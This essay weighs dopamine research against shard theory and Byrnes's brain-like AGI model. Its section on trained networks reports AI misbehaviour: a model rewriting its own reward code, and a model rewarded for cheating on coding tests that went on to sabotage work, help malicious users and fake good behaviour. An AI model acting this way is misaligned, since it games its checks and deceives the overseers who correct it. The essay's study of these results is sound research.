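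Both sides have conceded some points. The essay acknowledges that simple TD models cannot fully explain dopamine responses and that TD models may or may not be able to explain Jeong's data. Jeong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their framework is compatible with prediction errors in general and contains errors about the rates of events. Namboodiri told Mesa that discovering a circuit that computes a TD error was valuable, and that ANCCR also involves a difference in value between the current state and the previous one.

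The remaining disagreement, narrower than the papers' titles suggest, is over whether the brain updates its predictions at every moment or mainly when something important happens. Half of the tones that Burke's partly rewarded mice heard led to nothing, and a learner that updates at every moment with a fixed rate should have predicted reward a little less strongly after each of those tones. Yet the mice that learned began to lick after 87 tones, about the same as the 94 that mice needed when every tone was rewarded.

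## What shard theory needs from the brain, and what it keeps

Shard theory is neutral in the dispute over when the brain updates its predictions. When Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in September 2022, they said they were agnostic about the form of reinforcement learning in the brain. They needed only some process that strengthens the thoughts and actions that lead to reward. The theory could therefore hold even if much of the textbook account of dopamine is wrong, though some of its claims are more vulnerable than others.

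### Three assumptions and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner use "value" for any influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. A weakness for doughnuts and loyalty to a friend both count. People can have a value they don't approve of, such as a fear of spiders they would like to lose. A shard is a set of these influences that grew out of similar past rewards.

The theory makes three assumptions about the brain:

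1. The cortex starts out locally random. Genes lay out its large-scale plan but not its fine connections, so they cannot fix in advance which cells will come to represent death, say, or an embarrassing text message.
2. The brain does self-supervised learning. It constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself, and in this way it builds a model of the world.
3. The brain does reinforcement learning. Innate circuits produce reward in response to simple things, and the reward strengthens whatever led to it.

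Pope and Turner illustrate this with a baby and juice. Suppose an innate circuit produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink, and the reward strengthens a reflex to reach for a pouch in the middle of its view. Later, when the baby has a rough model of the room, it turns round to where the juice is. Seeing the pouch triggers the reflex, and the reward now also strengthens turning round. After many such episodes the baby has a juice shard, which favours any plan that the world model predicts will lead to juice. On this account the baby comes to value juice, not the activity of its sugar circuit, because it was thinking about the pouch when the reward came.

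When a reader asked for predictions that could turn out false, shard theory's proponents replied that it is "best falsified via its assumptions". Their reasoning would fail if the brain did no reinforcement learning, and shards would explain little about human values if evolution had built the mind largely out of specialised modules. They also accepted that the theory rules out few values, since people could acquire almost any value through a suitable history of rewards. Nobody has a record of all the rewards in a person's life, so this gives a theorist much the same freedom as hidden states do. Evidence about dopamine is valuable here because it tests the third assumption, that the brain does reinforcement learning, in animals whose rewards the experimenters control.

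### Reward as a teacher and not a goal

In July 2022 Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target. Reinforcement learning is standardly defined as a learner trying to maximise a reward signal, but Turner replies that reward, mechanically, only changes the learner. He treats whether the learner ends up wanting reward as a separate question, and thinks it usually won't.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Once the robot understands the button, it might seize the button to reward itself. Turner gives two reasons to doubt this. Past rewards strengthened finding and binning rubbish, not thinking about buttons. And if the robot could foresee the effect of rewarding itself for pressing the button,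 it would see that it would stop binning rubbish, which it currently cares about.

David Udell's 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, explains in the same way why most people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it is. Taking it would leave their other values with less influence over what they do, so those values steer them away from trying it.

Turner argues that training can select agents for getting a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, since evolution selected people for spreading their genes and few people make that their goal. Selection for reward also selects for whatever regularly comes with reward, such as tidy floors.

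de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, describes a tension between two demands on reward. It has to be simple enough to match innate signals, and it also has to be what the agent is trying to achieve. Turner in effect drops the second demand. People are an awkward case for him, as he partly admits. Offered pizza with no pleasure or pleasure with no pizza, he thinks most people would take the pleasure.

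Some mice keep pressing a lever that activates their dopamine cells with light, even when they get foot shocks. This behaviour fits both the view that they optimize for reward and Turner's account, in which each dopamine burst strengthens the pressing that led to it. A better test would be whether a mouse takes a new route to the light before any burst has reinforced that route. Sign-trackers, which gnaw a lever that signals food, give some support to Turner's account because they act as if the value had attached to an object in the world.

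### What a reward strengthens

The claim that reinforcement strengthens whatever led to reward depends on the fifth part of the textbook account, that dopamine acts as a teaching signal. It depends on the actor more than the critic, because shards influence decisions and don't estimate value. But "strengthens" can mean several things. The table shows how a baby's habit of reaching for a pouch changes over ten full pouches and then five empty ones. The juice is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the baby reaches every time.

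| What strengthens the habit | Strength after ten full pouches | Strength after five empty ones |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The reward prediction error | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Repeating the action | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The blocking experiments favour the second row, at least for learning about cues. Greenstreet's recordings from the tail of the striatum resemble the third row, which is awkward for shard theory. The habit influences decisions in a particular context, so it is a value by Pope and Turner's definition, yet it gets stronger while the pouches are empty. Greenstreet's mice formed these habits while working for water, so reward was still involved. Shard theorists could add repetition to the list of things that strengthen a shard, but they would then have to accept that some of a person's values reflect what the person did more than what was rewarding.

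Coddington's model, which doesn't use learned values, fits shard theory better than the textbook critic. If that model is right, dopamine sets only how fast a shard forms.

The two-step task of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues is a bigger problem. Rewards in that task seem to have changed the mice's next choices by providing information about which port was good, not through dopamine. In shard theory's terms, the world model changed and the shards did not, which the second assumption allows. But anyone watching a mouse return to a rewarded port would have wrongly credited reinforcement. Pope and Turner explain much of human behaviour by the rewards that must have strengthened it, and those explanations could be wrong in the same way.

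So reward does strengthen actions, and the actor half of the fifth claim is enough to support that. This is weaker than the claim that past reward explains an animal's behavior.

### Values that depend on context

A learner with different preferences in different states already has contextual values, so this part of shard theory needs none of the five textbook claims. Pope and Turner use contextual values to explain why people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. Someone who simply weighed sweetness against health could walk down the aisle and decide there. If the desire for sweets is strong only when they are in view, it makes sense to avoid seeing them. Incentive salience explains this avoidance equally well, since the presence of a cue can raise wanting without any change in what the person has learned.

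Pope and Turner add that shards are most active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened them. They base this on introspection, observation of people and intuitions about reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that they have no good account of why immediate and delayed money should activate different shards, and that a pigeon experiment seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost bias.

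The rats that suddenly needed salt are a harder case for shard theory. No past reward had drawn them to the lever, so the theory as stated in 2022 implies that they would have kept away. A reader raised this result along with the finding that females of many mammal species avoid the young of their species until they give birth, then immediately care for their own. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted that shard theory "loses points" on both.

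Pope went further in a June 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He granted that no reward in the rats' lives had taught them that salt was good, and he proposed a mechanism that he also credited to Steven Byrnes. An innate circuit learns to predict the taste of salt from whatever the rest of the brain represents, so it becomes linked to the lever. When the body runs short of salt, the circuit makes anything linked to it attractive.

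Filan objected that this doesn't sound like simple reinforcement learning, where reward strengthens whatever came just before it. Pope answered with an example from language models. Engineers can label training text as showing good or bad behaviour, and the model learns to produce both kinds. A label at the start then determines which kind it writes. In the rat, the body's current need would act as the label.

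This repair seems workable, but it changes the theory. The lever now attracts the animal because an innate circuit acts on a learned prediction at that moment, not because of past reinforcement. The repair also relies on a stored prediction of salt, which a dopamine signal about value alone could not teach. The experiments on flavours and neutral sounds, which damage the third textbook claim, therefore make Pope's mechanism more believable. He expects such mechanisms mainly for needs that would kill an animal before it could learn about them. The claim that values are contextual otherwise survives, but not all of a context's influence comes from past rewards.

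### Crude circuits that teach different things

Pope and Turner call the innate reward circuitry crude. Udell describes circuits that detect only simple sensory patterns and so have to reinforce "blindly". Sophistication comes later, through learning, and Pope told Filan that learned reinforcers provide part of it. For example, if a trainer always makes a sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound becomes rewarding in itself.

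Findings from the tail of the striatum are good evidence for crude detection. A mouse learns to avoid particular places and objects from a rough signal about loud, sudden or new things. The juice example follows the same pattern, with sugar in place of threat.

Shard theory's description of reward circuitry as "crude" could also suggest a single reward signal, and its juice example reads that way. Mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum contradict this, since they stopped learning from air puffs but not from other bad outcomes. Shard theory doesn't need the textbook claim that dopamine sends one signal everywhere. Separate signals might even help the theory, since they make it easier for shards to conflict, as they are supposed to.

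The same experiments fit less well with the idea that values begin with reinforcement. Mice seem to expect some threat from an unfamiliar object before it has done anything to them. Pope allows for innate reflexes, such as pulling a hand back from a hot stove, but caution towards anything new is broader than a reflex. It is slight evidence for the kind of specialised brain modules that shard theory's proponents said would count against it. The evidence is only slight because it covers one brain region and a few triggers.

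Shard theory assumes that the brain learns what follows what through self-supervised prediction, and learns what to do through reinforcement. Dopamine signals about flavours and neutral sounds suggest that dopamine takes part in both. This refutes neither assumption, since neither specifies which chemical is involved. But a burst of dopamine is no longer a reliable sign that something has just rewarded the animal and strengthened a value.

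### A history of rewards

If values record past reinforcement, they depend on how the brain assigns credit for reward. Udell guesses that the brain has an innate rule that, when reward arrives, strengthens the computations that ran during the last 30 seconds, except those already running just before that. Random fidgets would get some credit too, but they would fade because they don't regularly come before reward.

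This rule works backward from the reward, as does the ANCCR model of Jeong and colleagues, though ANCCR also subtracts how often an event occurs anyway. Shard theory therefore doesn't need the fourth textbook claim, that the brain predicts forward from each state. If anything, the backward view fits shard theory better.

Results from the laboratory behind ANCCR suggest that knowing which rewards an animal received is not enough to predict its values. Burke's mice learned more from each reward when rewards came further apart, so the size of a shard might depend more on how long it has been forming than on how many rewards contributed to it. Pope and Turner did not specify a learning rate, so they could adopt Burke's rule, though it began to fail when rewards were an hour apart and may not extend to human childhood.

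The memory-erasure experiment is harder to reconcile with shard theory. In the theory's juice example, a reward changes only the computations that were active before it. In the experiment, rewards after one tone weakened what mice had learned about another. If the finding holds up outside the laboratory that built the model, a baby who starts getting juice from cups could lose its attachment to pouches without ever finding an empty one, and shard theory has no process that would cause this.

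The dopamine evidence helps shard theory on another point. Udell says that the biggest thing the theory can't explain is probably why credit assignment improves with age. Older people are better at seeing which of their actions was the mistake, but crude innate circuits should have no access to that understanding. The experiments on hidden states suggest that these circuits have some access. The teaching signal in those experiments depended on the prefrontal cortex, so it may improve as the cortex's model of the world improves. This doesn't explain how someone learns from a mistake years later, when no reward or punishment follows.

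### Learning that is not conditioning

One critic with a background in cognitive science found shard theory too narrow compared with psychology's account of human learning, in which conditioning, or learning through rewards and punishments, is one of several kinds of learning. A person on a diet can notice the juice, remember the diet and reach for water. People probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from others, by imitating them or being told. The critic also doubted that every learned attraction involves a concept in the world model, since a person can reach for the juice box out of habit.

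Pope and Turner had already said that their account left out imitation, culture and moral reflection. The objection is therefore less of a refutation, but the omission is large if those routes supply most adult values. The value-free habits found in the tail of the striatum give some support to the point about concepts, because they link a sound to a turn and apparently represent nothing that the mouse wants.

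A reader who reported 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience, mainly studying the reward system, agreed with the critic and went further. The reader thinks shard theory is right about networks trained by reinforcement learning but importantly wrong about humans, who choose explicit goals through a separate process. The reader also disputed Turner's argument about reward, saying that a system that predicts reward well and can reflect on what produces it is likely to work out what reward is and start to aim for it.

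The evidence from the accumbens supports the premise that animals have a critic that predicts reward. It does not show that having a critic makes an animal want reward as such, and the sign-trackers suggest that it doesn't have to. But Turner has since limited his argument to methods that adjust a network's choices directly and do no planning. Animals plan, and the salt-deprived rats acted on an outcome they had never enjoyed. So his conclusion about people rests on observations, such as that most people don't take heroin, and gets little support from the theory of those methods.

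### Heritable values

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a critique arguing that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate, and that the genetics of behaviour contradicts this view. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. Miller cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in twins, in which average heritability was 0.49. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and there are similar findings for religious, moral and economic attitudes. For some traits, heritability grows with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adults. Miller would expect heritability to shrink with age if genes only set up a few simple rewards at birth and experience did the rest.

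Pope replied that he had never meant to defend a blank slate, and guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory concerns how genes influence these traits. Genes can alter the reward circuits, and different rewards then teach different values. Turner added that heritable differences in the wiring of the cortex don't mean that genes specify circuits for, say, recognising a dog.

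Byrnes argued that we should expect heritability to rise with age, because people need time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit their innate rewards. A child might not meet the arguments that appeal to her until she is an adult. He also noted that humans have roughly 25,000 genes but 100 trillion connections between brain cells. He guessed that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

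These replies reconcile the theory with Miller's figures, but they also mean that almost no heritability figure could count against it. A known path from genes through a teaching signal to a learned value would support it. Flagel's two bred lines of rats come close to showing one, since they differ both in their dopamine response to the lever and in whether the lever attracts them.

Nobody has found such a path for abstract human values. When Filan pressed Pope on religious behaviour, Pope suggested that innate circuits might detect a state such as awe and reward it more strongly in some people than in others. Byrnes said he did not know what kind of innate reward would make a person sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, and called it an important open question.

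### Networks that people train

None of this settles what reinforcement learning does to AI systems. Pope told Filan that the resemblance between brains and trained networks is startling, and he treats human development as a model for alignment. But a network's learning rule is no mystery that dopamine recordings have to solve, because engineers wrote it. In the simplest policy gradient method, a common way of training networks by reward, each update is:

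Δθ = αR ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward, R, only scales the step. In this respect Turner's description of reward as something that shapes the learner is accurate whatever dopamine turns out to do. What the network ends up wanting is still a matter for experiment.

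By 2025 Turner thought reward optimizers more likely than he had in 2022, though he still didn't expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously. He had assumed in his 2022 argument that a learner forms its first aims before it has any idea of reward, as children do. But language models first learn from a vast amount of text that includes long discussions of reward. They can therefore already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement begins, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

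Models often find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program to pass its tests, but Turner distinguishes this from optimizing reward. As evidence against reward optimization, he cites an Anthropic experiment that led a model in stages towards chances to rewrite its own reward code, which it did in well under one per cent of trials. We can't infer the model's motive from the low rate, and Turner concedes that nobody can yet reliably test why a model acts as it does. He says he would be wrong if a system, after standard training, chose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings and tried to influence the signal itself.

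In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat on real coding tasks, then used reinforcement that rewarded it for cheating. Once the model cheated, it also became more likely to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The rewarded behaviour was the same in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. That fits the idea that reinforcement strengthens whatever thinking produced the action.

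In the same experiment, safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Shard theory would predict this dependence on context. It has more trouble explaining why cheating on code spread to sabotage and deceit in situations where no reward had ever strengthened them.

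## Many dopamine signals and the steering-and-learning model of brain-like AGI

The dopamine evidence could undermine Byrnes's theory more than Pope and Turner's, because his gives the cortex, striatum, hypothalamus and brainstem separate jobs, with dopamine running between them. He first published the theory as a series of online posts in 2022, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes the latest revision. Programmers may one day build an AGI on the brain's principles, and Byrnes studies motivation to learn how they could give it safe motives.

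### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem begins with random connections, and its output is useless to the animal at first but improves with experience. It includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which has specific rules built in. Byrnes compares these to the rules in a company's software, such as which form to attach to a Texas tax return. A rule in the brain might be to grow goosebumps when cold, or to start rewarding the cortex for finding food when the body is underfed.

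The genome can specify these rules only in terms of cells whose function is predictable in advance. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and makes them run. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise birds, but which of its cells do so depends on the mouse's experience, so the genome cannot wire those cells to the running circuit in advance. Byrnes concludes that the Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing. That would explain why mammals process visual input in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus.

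It also creates a problem for Byrnes, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt or popularity, yet it has to evaluate whether a plan to pay off a debt is a good one.

### Thoughts and their scorecard

Byrnes solves this with a go-between. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a "thought", meaning everything a person is perceiving, remembering and intending at that moment. Sensory input limits which thoughts are possible. For example, someone sitting at a desk cannot sincerely think they are scuba diving. Within those limits, reinforcement learning influences which thought comes up.

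Next, the Thought Assessors grade the thought. These are perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors, mostly in the striatum and part of the amygdala. Each learns to predict a single signal from the innate circuits, such as the release of a stress hormone or the taste of salt, and together their predictions form a scorecard. The genome fixes which signals are on the scorecard, so there is a predictor for goosebumps but not for debt, and experience determines how each thought scores. Byrnes compares the predictors to teaching assistants who at first hand out marks at random and improve because a professor corrects their worst mistakes. These corrections are easy enough to build into the genome because they only require knowing the right answer afterwards, for example that an animal that has just had an electric shock should have been freezing a moment earlier.

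One heading on the card is valence, meaning how good or bad the thought is overall. The Steering Subsystem combines the whole card with information about hunger, pain and so on to set the actual valence. If that is strongly positive, the thought persists and can control behaviour, and if it is strongly negative, the cortex replaces the thought with another.

The actual valence is often a copy of the striatum's guess. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (2022, revised 2024), Byrnes describes feeling cold downstairs and going up to fetch a sweater. Nothing good has happened yet during the thirty-second walk, so the innate circuits use the striatum's positive guess as the actual valence, and he keeps climbing. He calls this defer-to-predictor mode. When he puts the sweater on, the brainstem detects warmth and sets the valence itself. This is override mode, and it trains the guess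 for next time.

An override can also reject a predictor's guess. The therapist David Burns describes curing his fear of heights as a schoolboy by standing at the top of a ladder until the terror stopped, about 15 minutes later. Byrnes suggests that the fear predictors kept signalling danger until an innate circuit overrode them and calmed the body because nothing was happening. In his account, the mismatch between the predictions and the override then retrained the predictors. He admits that this explanation is speculation on top of speculation.

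Byrnes also defines value differently from the textbook. Suppose a cue is followed by a drop of juice worth 1 and, a minute later, by another worth 3. Without discounting, the textbook value of the cue is 4. In Byrnes's preferred version, the guess predicts only the next override, so it is 1 until the first drop arrives and 3 afterwards. He argues that people don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. An experimenter could check whether adding the second drop increases the dopamine response to the cue. But Byrnes thinks the truth is somewhere between the two versions, and points out that each can imitate the other if reward is allowed to depend on value, so the result might not show which is right.

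### The rat, the lever and the salt

An override can explain why the rats ran to a lever they had always avoided as soon as their bodies seemed to lack salt. Their valence predictor had learned that the lever was bad, say −1, and a separate predictor had learned that it meant a salty taste. Neither prediction changed when the drugs took effect, but the innate circuit responded differently to the prediction of salt because it contains a rule that salt is good for an animal that lacks it.

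Suppose the circuit's own verdict is +1 and the guess is −1. Byrnes thinks the circuit probably takes a weighted average of the two instead of switching completely to its own verdict. If its own verdict has a weight of 0.8, the actual valence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the rat approaches before any learning has taken place. The override then trains the guess. The error is 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the guess rises from −1 to −0.2.

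Zhang's model has no such step. The body's state adjusts a stored value on the spot, but the stored value itself stays at −1, so the lever becomes fully repulsive again once the rat recovers. In Byrnes's model, a recovered rat should dislike the lever less than before, at least while the innate circuit is accepting the guess. This difference would disappear if the predictor had learned about the lever only for times of salt hunger, which it could do because it also receives information about the body's state.

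The error of 1.6 is a problem for Byrnes because, if dopamine carries it, dopamine should rise the first time a salt-deprived rat sees the lever. He is open to the idea that dopamine carries the corrected answer instead of the error, but the corrected answer also rises, from −1 to 0.6. In recordings by Jackson Cone and colleagues, accumbens dopamine did not respond to a cue for salt until the rats had had plenty of experience of salt while they needed it. Byrnes could say that the salt predictor was too weak in that experiment, or that the valence signal in his model runs through other dopamine neurons. Recording dopamine throughout the striatum on the rats' first run to the lever would show whether he is right.

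Byrnes has a better explanation for why thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water no more than they pulled a chain for food. He proposes that predictors of bodily events, such as tasting salt, respond only to what is about to happen, while the valence predictor looks much further ahead. In the salt experiment, the salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew. The thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to a flap and open it, so on his account their taste predictors did not respond when they chose, and their valence predictor had never learned that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat.

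An unplanned result from the same line of research supports him. Rats that had learned the task while hungry pressed the lever often even when they were full, but they didn't open the flap to get the food. Rats trained while full and tested hungry did the reverse. The rats' current appetite affected how they used the flap but not the lever, because the flap was closer to the food. The smell of food at the flap might also explain this, but a later experiment that varied the distance more carefully also found that prior experience mattered less when consequences were immediate.

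Anthony Dickinson, who ran many of these experiments, had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he went looking for watermelon because he was thirsty, and felt no nausea until he could see the stalls.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague looks like an exception. Rats pressed a disconnected lever more when they lacked salt, although they had always had to walk from the lever to the drink. But rats that had pressed the lever for salt water pressed no more than rats that had pressed it for plain water and received salt water without pressing. Byrnes infers that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which left them generally eager, and the lever was the obvious thing to try. This fits the equal pressing, though he worked it out after seeing the result. He also lists ways he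 could be wrong. For example, the rats in the original salt experiment may have been slightly short of salt before, and ordinary learning from that experience might have been enough to explain their behavior. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, because some bodily reactions in people do respond to distant prospects.

### How Byrnes changed his mind about dopamine

Byrnes's 2021 post on phasic dopamine proposed that the same burst means different things in different places. Everywhere, a burst makes a loop between cortex and striatum more active the next time a similar situation comes up, and a dip makes it less active. He suggested that these loops receive different kinds of training signal:

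- A general reward prediction error, about how well life is going, trains the areas that weigh up unlike things, such as eating now or saving the food for later.
- Local reward errors train particular skills. If Han Solo is shooting while Chewbacca steers, each learns faster from his own score than from a shared one.
- Supervised errors tell a circuit what it should have done. After a blow to the head, the signal means "you should have flinched".

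The tail of the caudate, the primate equivalent of the mouse's tail of the striatum, did not fit this list easily, because dopamine there rises when bad things happen. The tail receives input from a visual area that recognises objects, and Byrnes guessed that this loop chooses what to look at. If so, when an animal spots a lion hidden in the grass, the planning areas would get a dip in dopamine because a lion is bad news, while the visual loop would get a burst for having found it.

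In January 2023 he added a note saying that the post had important errors, though he still thought it contained "lots of big kernels of truth". In a comment he wrote that practically everything he had said about neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, and that he no longer knew why he had believed his proposal for how the brain computes the prediction. He still stood by his reasons for expecting more than one training signal. The revised fifth post drops most of its discussion of dopamine's diversity, because Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that a main piece of evidence in that discussion, recordings from mice in a complex task, had a different explanation. The recordings are apparently Ben Engelhard's data, which led Lee, Daw and colleagues to split a reward error into features.

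### The 2021 guesses and later recordings

The general reward error has held up well in the accumbens. When Byrnes wrote, Gadagkar's 2016 recordings in songbirds gave good support for local errors. Fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the birds' VTA project to the singing system, and those were the ones that signalled errors in the song.

His extension of local errors to ordinary movement did less well. He suggested that loops controlling muscles might get a reward for fast, efficient, low-strain movement, so that a well-practised movement would produce no error and a large one would produce both positive and negative errors. The dopamine signal in the tail of the mouse striatum does shrink with practice and grow with the size of a turn. But it never dipped at a turn, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual tones, although the turn was the same. A score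 for muscular efficiency should not depend on which sound the mouse heard. Greenstreet's action prediction error, which compares the turn with the one expected after that sound, fits better and does not involve reward.

The threat signals resemble Byrnes's supervised errors, since a puff of air causes a dopamine burst that teaches the mouse something. But they teach something different. A supervised error such as "you should have flinched" would train a reflex, whereas mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum still reacted to the puff and only failed to learn a choice from it. Byrnes had assigned supervised errors mainly to the amygdala and part of the frontal cortex, so the mouse results leave his proposal largely untested in those regions.

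The guess about attention has the least support. If tail dopamine rewarded mice for noticing danger, mice without it should have been worse at noticing the lunging monster, but they ran home from it as fast as the others. Stimulating the tail while mice collected water at a port should have made them look at that port more, but they avoided it instead. The guess could still be right about primates, because the tail of the caudate in monkeys receives much more visual input from object-recognition areas than the tail in mice does. In the 2024 revision, Byrnes still treats the tail as a special case, separate from four other regions where dopamine rises at unpleasant events. He assigns those four to predictors of bodily reactions such as freezing.

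### A model that fits every recording

Byrnes once presented the variety of dopamine signals as a point in his favour, writing that almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron's activity and an animal's behaviour was probably consistent with his model. A commenter replied that this should worry him, because we learn no more about dopamine from a model that allows for every recorded firing pattern than we do from the recordings themselves. The commenter asked for a plausible pattern that the model rules out, or an odd one that it predicts and other models do not.

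Byrnes accepted that the passage had problems. He explained that he had been arguing against the 1990s theory that dopamine is a single learning signal with one clear function, whereas recordings show dozens of signals that correlate with many different things. He agreed that it is easy to think of hypotheses with dozens of signals, and said that the literature has many and that "nobody serious actually believes that old theory from the 1990s anymore". He still thought the point worth making, and it had led to useful feedback.

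The reply concedes most of the objection. Evidence against a single signal supports every theory with several signals equally, so it gives no reason to prefer Byrnes's. Byrnes also dismisses the old theory too quickly. Few researchers would now defend the idea that dopamine sends the same message to every target, but Uchida's laboratory and others still defend the temporal-difference error and have since strengthened the case for it.

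As for the missing predictions, Byrnes said that he has many more opinions about dopamine and the basal ganglia but has written down very few of them, because publishing them might help people build AGI and would do little to make it safe. He would make an exception if an important point about safety depended on them. This is consistent with his view that brain-like AGI is dangerous and that nobody knows how to control it. But nobody else can check the details he hasn't published, so readers can give him credit only for the published parts of the model and can't count the unpublished predictions as evidence for it.

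Byrnes's published work does rule some things out. If the headings on the scorecard are innate, the same small group of amygdala cells should drive the same bodily reaction in every animal, while the events that trigger it differ between animals. The fifth post offers partial support by citing a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues, in which two groups of amygdala cells that differ from the embryo onwards responded in different circumstances and connected to different targets. A stronger test would be to activate the dopamine neurons that supply one such group just after a harmless sound. If Byrnes is right, the animal should later respond to the sound with that group's reaction and no other.

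### Where the training signals come from

Four findings from the dopamine research bear on the broader claims that Byrnes carries over to AI.

| Finding | Innate circuits supply the training signals | The cortex learns from scratch | All desires come from innate reward | A brain-like AGI will have a reward function slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors depend on beliefs | Only partly true | Weak support | Little effect | The same reward code can teach different things |
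| Habits form without value | A probable exception | Little effect | An exception, if habits count as desires | Reward code may not cover everything learned |
| Rewards change choices without dopamine | Little effect | Fits | Little effect | Reward also works as information |
| The error circuit is inborn | Supports | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

The inborn circuit is the finding that best supports Byrnes's model, in which a loop runs from predictors in the striatum to innate circuitry and back through dopamine neurons. When nothing overrides a new prediction, it becomes the correct answer for the one before it, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 gives an error of 0.6. Campbell and colleagues found that the connection from the accumbens to the dopamine neurons performs this kind of subtraction, even in untrained mice. But they used light in place of water, so their result shows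 that the calculation is inborn, not which events the brain treats as good.

Belief-dependent errors weaken the first claim more than its wording suggests. Inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex changed the dopamine signal when mice had to infer what kind of trial they were in. The model can accommodate this because the innate circuits pass on learned guesses much of the time. When a reader asked Byrnes whether all the information that guides thinking at those times comes from the learned part of the brain, he answered that it basically does. So although innate circuits have final control, much of the brain's moment-to-moment training signal comes from what it has already learned.

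Dopamine responses to neutral sounds are harder to fit into the model. In Costa's experiment, dopamine rose when a familiar sound followed the wrong familiar sound. No gene could contain a rule about those two sounds, and neither had led to food, so the Steering Subsystem could respond only if the cortex sent it a general signal such as "surprise". Byrnes could add such a signal, since he already includes an innate drive for curiosity. But the rats apparently learned which sound followed which, and a general surprise signal doesn't contain that information. The cortex would have to supply it, and Byrnes already makes the cortex responsible for predicting sensory input. Dopamine would then be helping with a kind of learning that he says doesn't need reward.

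Action prediction errors are a clearer exception, if Greenstreet's interpretation is right, because no innate circuit evaluates whether the action was good. Byrnes could fit them into his framework as another supervised error, with the mouse's own action as the correct answer. But that answer would then come from the animal's behaviour rather than from a rule in the genome.

### A cortex that starts from nothing

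Byrnes names researchers on both sides of the second claim. Randall O'Reilly explicitly accepts that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes thinks that Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and many people who build computer models of the brain would too. He says most evolutionary psychologists disagree, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who believe that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others think that evolution "pretrained" the cortex, much as engineers pretrain a network before adapting it to a particular task. The magazine Asterisk has published an article in favour of Byrnes's overall model, though this doesn't settle how the cortex develops.

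Dopamine research provides little evidence about it either, because most of the experiments concern the striatum. Recurrent networks that learned hidden states from prediction errors alone offer weak support, since they show that a system can learn such states without starting with them. Blanco-Pozo's mice also offer weak support, because their choices changed after each reward without any apparent help from dopamine. A cortex that learns to predict what comes next would use rewards this way, as clues about which port is currently good.

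Innate caution towards new objects counts slightly against shard theory, but Byrnes would expect it, because he places such reactions in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Some mice have dopamine responses to pictures before any training, and these may come from the superior colliculus, which is on his list of innate structures. However, he can assign any inborn ability to the 10 per cent of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch, so his claim has to be tested against evidence about the cortex itself. In its 2021 form, the claim is that the cortex and its neighbours are no better than chance at helping the animal until they have learned something. If so, silencing a newborn's cortex should leave its useful behaviour intact, apart from anything the cortex had already learned in the womb.

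### Whether every desire starts with an innate reward

Byrnes's third claim covers compassion and justice as well as hunger, though it doesn't imply that there is a gene for justice. Someone on a hunger strike has learned what freedom is through the cortex, but Byrnes thinks the idea motivates them only because it connects to something innate. He asks why such a person cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. Any answer that cites a further goal raises the same question about that goal, until the answer is that something just feels good or bad. He suspects that much of the motivation comes from social instincts such as pride, because people tend to connect thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others.

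One of Byrnes's arguments is that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and would certainly not start fighting for justice. This holds for a learner trained only by reward. But if each action also made the program slightly more likely to repeat it, as seems to happen in Greenstreet's mice, the program would drift from random moves into fixed habits without any reward. Those habits would be arbitrary, so Byrnes would still have a good reply about justice, but the example shows that persistent behaviour does not always need a reward.

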